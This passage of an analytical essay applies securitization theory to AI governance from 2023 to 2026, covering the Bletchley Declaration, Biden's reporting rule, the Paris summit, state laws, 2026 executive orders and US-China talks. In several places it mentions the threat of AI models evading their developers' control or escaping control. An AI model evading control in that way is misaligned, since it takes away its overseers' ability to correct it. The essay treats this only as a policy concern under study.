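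The Bletchley Declaration is the best single document for the incomplete macrosecuritization reading. The United States and China both accepted in it that AI could cause a catastrophe, even while Washington was restricting chip sales to China. Neither country agreed to any measure that would limit its own actions. The signatories promised to study the risks together and to build "risk-based policies", which could differ according to "national circumstances". They recommended rules that were "pro-innovation and proportionate". Their only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024.

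The same passages support classifying the events as riskification, except that "pro-innovation and proportionate" is the language of ordinary trade-offs. The signatories did not state a minimum level of safety that they would insist on.

Michael Frank's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes the delegates as fairly confident that testing and closer public oversight could manage the risks. They considered current systems "relatively easily controlled" and not an existential risk, though they also resolved to define decisions that people should never hand over to AI. This supports the reading of 2023 as a failed securitization, since few governments declare an emergency over something they think they can control. But the warnings had been mainly about future systems, and a delegate could believe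 that GPT-4 was safe and still fear its successors.

Frank also noticed that the discussion of cybersecurity covered only threats from criminals and other non-state groups, whereas many people working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington worried about China. Rivalry may therefore have shaped the summit by keeping a divisive subject off the agenda. That would explain how the two powers could agree on a text, but not why the text contained no limits on AI.

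### Which disagreements more evidence could settle

Some of these disputes, such as whose acceptance counts, are about definitions, so archival evidence won't resolve them. Ministers and diplomats endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but no parliament voted on it. An analyst who follows Sears and looks mainly at the great powers will give little weight to Britain's enthusiasm. One who follows Roe will ask who had the power to authorize the measures, and for the American reporting rule that was the president alone.

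Another question is whether convening a summit is an extraordinary measure. Governments hold summits on tax and fishing, so a summit on AI breaks no rules and isn't extraordinary under the Copenhagen definition. Bletchley looks more like securitization by Balzacq's looser standard, since it led to a series of summits devoted to AI. The guest list was also unusual. Frank counted nine countries on it, including China, that belonged to none of the main groups of governments already discussing AI.

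Scholars also disagree about whether risk-based measures count as security. Lingevičius cites research on Frontex, the European Union's border agency, which used risk and avoided declaring an emergency while controls gradually became normal. If security can grow through routine, the absence of emergency measures in 2023 does not show that AI stayed in ordinary politics. Someone who follows Corry would answer that this is why risk needs its own category.

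Other disagreements are about facts that evidence could settle. Did British or American officials consider binding limits and drop them because they expected China to refuse? Would China have refused? Did the clause on human control enter Biden's order because of the open letters, or because companies were already testing for such behaviour? Minutes and drafts could answer most of these questions, and the answers would change how plausible each reading is. For example, if officials never discussed binding limits, rivalry with China cannot explain why they set none.

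### How the choice of texts shapes the result

Even two accounts of the same meeting can suggest different classifications. The United Nations press release on the July 2023 debate, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, leaves out Brazil's warning about securitizing AI, Russia's doubts about the venue and China's "pause button". It also reports that Mozambique's minister noted "credible evidence" of a real risk from AI, although he had only said what states should do if such evidence emerged. A researcher who coded the press release would find a more united and more alarmed Council than one who coded the official record.

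The problem is larger when researchers compare countries. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang studied official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They moved a window of 15 words through the texts and linked terms that often appeared in it together. They measured the strength of each link with normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

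NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 0 if the terms appear together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always do. Guo and Zhang also identified the terms with the most links to others.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
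| Most connected term | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety and security) |
| Term most closely linked to "safety" or *anquan* | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |
| What the government is managing, according to Guo and Zhang | A product to certify | A system to make reliable | A service to keep in line with social and political order |

They conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. If they are right, the Bletchley signatories may have agreed on the word "safety" without agreeing on what it meant. This would hinder cooperation even between friendly governments.

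The evidence for the European link is much stronger than the evidence for the American one. A word that occurs once falls inside exactly 15 windows. In the American figures, "robustness" and "reliability" fall inside 15 windows each, so each apparently occurred only once. The main finding about what safety means in the United States therefore rests on one or two passages. In the European figures, "health" falls inside 975 windows, 715 of which also contain "safety". Much of that overlap may come from a single stock phrase, however, since the AI Act repeatedly refers to "health, safety and fundamental rights".

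Guo and Zhang also go too far when they argue that the three govern different objects and so are not competing over a single asset. American officials and Chinese companies want the same advanced chips, even though their governments define safety differently.

"Extinction", "survival" and "humanity" are not among the twenty terms most closely linked to safety in any of the three sets of texts. This does not prove that governments had turned the alarm into regulation, as a supporter of riskification might argue, because regulations and strategy papers are mostly about procedures, while people expressed the alarm in letters and speeches. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells included scientists' statements and found macrosecuritization. The kind of text researchers choose to read can therefore largely determine their answer.

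It is better to follow a single claim from one kind of text to another. Von der Leyen and Sunak repeated the May statement's warning about extinction in speeches, but it appears in neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the reporting rule. The warning about losing control spread further. The March letter's signatories asked whether humanity should risk it, the Bletchley signatories mentioned "issues of control", and Biden's officials included it in their definition of a dangerous model. Governments seem to have accepted the part of the alarm that they could test for.

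### Does the date of judgement matter?

In December 2023, an observer could point to new institutes, a reporting rule and a declaration signed by both the United States and China. By February 2025, the American rule was gone and the summits were about other subjects, so the observer might have called the effort a failure. Late in 2026, when the presidents of both countries were discussing AI, the effort might have looked unfinished again.

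Later events cannot change what governments accepted in 2023, but they can show how firmly governments accepted it, as they did with the Soviet Union and biological weapons. Later events are not needed to decide whether companies paused training in 2023, but they are needed to test a claim that the process is still under way.

None of the theorists made forecasts for AI after 2023. The expectations below are inferences from the three readings.

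| Reading | What one would expect after 2023 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete macrosecuritization, with rivalry as the obstacle | Governments keep describing a danger to everyone; national measures multiply while rivalry is intense; agreement becomes easier when relations improve | Relations improve and nobody proposes shared limits |
| Riskification | Testing and reporting become permanent, spread to new places and survive changes of government | Governments abolish the rules to save money or help industry, or resort to emergency measures |
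| Failed securitization | Officials stop mentioning extinction and weigh AI safety against growth; campaigners have to start again | Governments adopt stronger measures and give the danger to humanity as their reason |

### What happened in 2024 and 2025

The reporting rule did not last, because President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This counts against riskification in the United States, since the precaution was not secure enough to outlast Biden's presidency. The rescission is weaker evidence about attitudes to AI, because Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders and actions on the same day.

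Britain's institute survived a change of governing party in July 2024, as one would expect on the riskification reading. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech.

The later summits went less well for the people who had raised the alarm. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. But the French hosts of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, gave much more attention to investment and public benefits. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". China and about sixty others signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. British officials complained that it did not deal adequately with national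 security.

The Paris summit best fits the reading of a failed securitization. If rivalry with China had been the only obstacle, the American government might have said that it favoured restraint but could not trust Beijing. Vance instead argued against restraint itself and aimed much of his criticism at European regulation.

Laws in the American states support the opposite conclusion. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. In September 2025 he signed a milder one, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that Biden had used, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. New York and Illinois passed similar laws. The law firm Morrison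 Foerster called Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Risk management in the United States had therefore moved from Washington to the states. In December 2025, Trump objected to state regulation of AI in an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), partly because differing rules made compliance harder for start-ups. This is an argument from ordinary politics, in which safety is weighed against the cost of doing business.

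### The tests of 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting companies to let US officials examine their most advanced models for 30 days before wider release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) noted that an earlier outline had suggested 90 days and that the final order explicitly ruled out licensing. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks.

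Ten days later Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models. The government did not publish the order, but Anthropic said it cited national security authorities, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that the company cut off all its customers to ensure compliance.

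The government's secret order that a company withdraw a product came closer to an extraordinary measure than any government measure of 2023, but its purpose was to protect the nation rather than humanity. Sears's account of national securitization fits the order better than riskification, which would not lead one to expect it. Still, the order applied to citizens of allied as well as rival countries, so great-power competition is only part of the explanation.

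The talks between the United States and China are the most direct test of whether rivalry was the obstacle. In September 2026 the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, and according to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

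These talks count against the view that the alarm ended in 2023, because the fear of losing control had reached the leaders of both great powers. But they do not yet confirm the incomplete macrosecuritization reading. An incident channel helps two rivals avoid misunderstandings while both continue to build AI, and neither leader is known to have proposed a limit on training that would bind his own country.

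People outside government have again asked for such limits. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. A year later Rendall and colleagues warned that unless the superpowers worked together, AI itself might win the race "and all humanity loses". In November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits, which would change over time, to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). In May 2023 they had suggested limiting the growth of AI's capabilities.

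A defender of the failed-securitization reading can answer that campaigners often repeat demands that governments have refused. A government taking up the demand would count against this reading, but none has done so.

### Combining the readings

Each reading explains some events well and others badly, and the most natural way to combine them is as a sequence. In this account, scientists and company heads made a securitizing move on behalf of humanity, governments turned it into risk management, and rivalry between the great powers blocked anything stronger. This would explain how Sunak could read out a warning of extinction and then announce a testing institute, and why the Bletchley signatories accepted the possibility of catastrophe but agreed to no limits.

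The claim that rivalry blocked stronger measures is the weak point, because it assumes that somebody in government wanted them. Officials may have wanted binding limits and settled for testing because they expected China to refuse. Or they may have preferred testing from the start, because they doubted the danger or wanted the industry to grow, in which case rivalry blocked nothing. Both explanations fit the events of 2023, but they lead to different expectations about 2026. If officials had wanted limits, they could have proposed some in the talks with China. No such proposal became public, which slightly favours the second explanation, though the dialogue is new and governments rarely publish their first offers.

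In Guo and Zhang's account, governments securitized AI and then each translated the threat into its own legal and administrative habits, so one alarm became three kinds of policy. This explains why the European Union and China responded so differently without treating rivalry as the main cause, but not why neither stopped the training of larger models. The Chinese state has broad powers over its technology companies and could have ordered a halt without departing from those habits if its leaders had wanted one.

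One can also classify AI policy area by area. Max expects "differential securitization", in which officials succeed in some areas and fail in others. He expects them to have more trouble where their claims conflict with what professionals see in their own work, and less as AI comes closer to transforming whole societies. This fits details that are missing from the broader readings. Biden's officials set a far lower threshold for biological models than for others, and Trump's June order selects models by their cyber capabilities. It also fits the texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded, in which Americans who wrote about catastrophe and those who wrote about rivals largely discussed separate issues. "Catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times and never with "militarization", while "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

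This approach can fit any outcome, because an analyst who divides AI into enough areas can give each one the label that suits it. The analyst will then have little to say about the alarm of 2023, which was about AI in general. To be informative, the approach has to predict which area governments will securitize next. Max's idea about professional experience suggests one answer. By 2026 officials could test whether a model was able to break into computer networks, and security professionals could check the results, whereas human extinction remained a forecast. If this difference matters, governments will take extraordinary measures against loss of control only after engineers have seen models escape control in practice.
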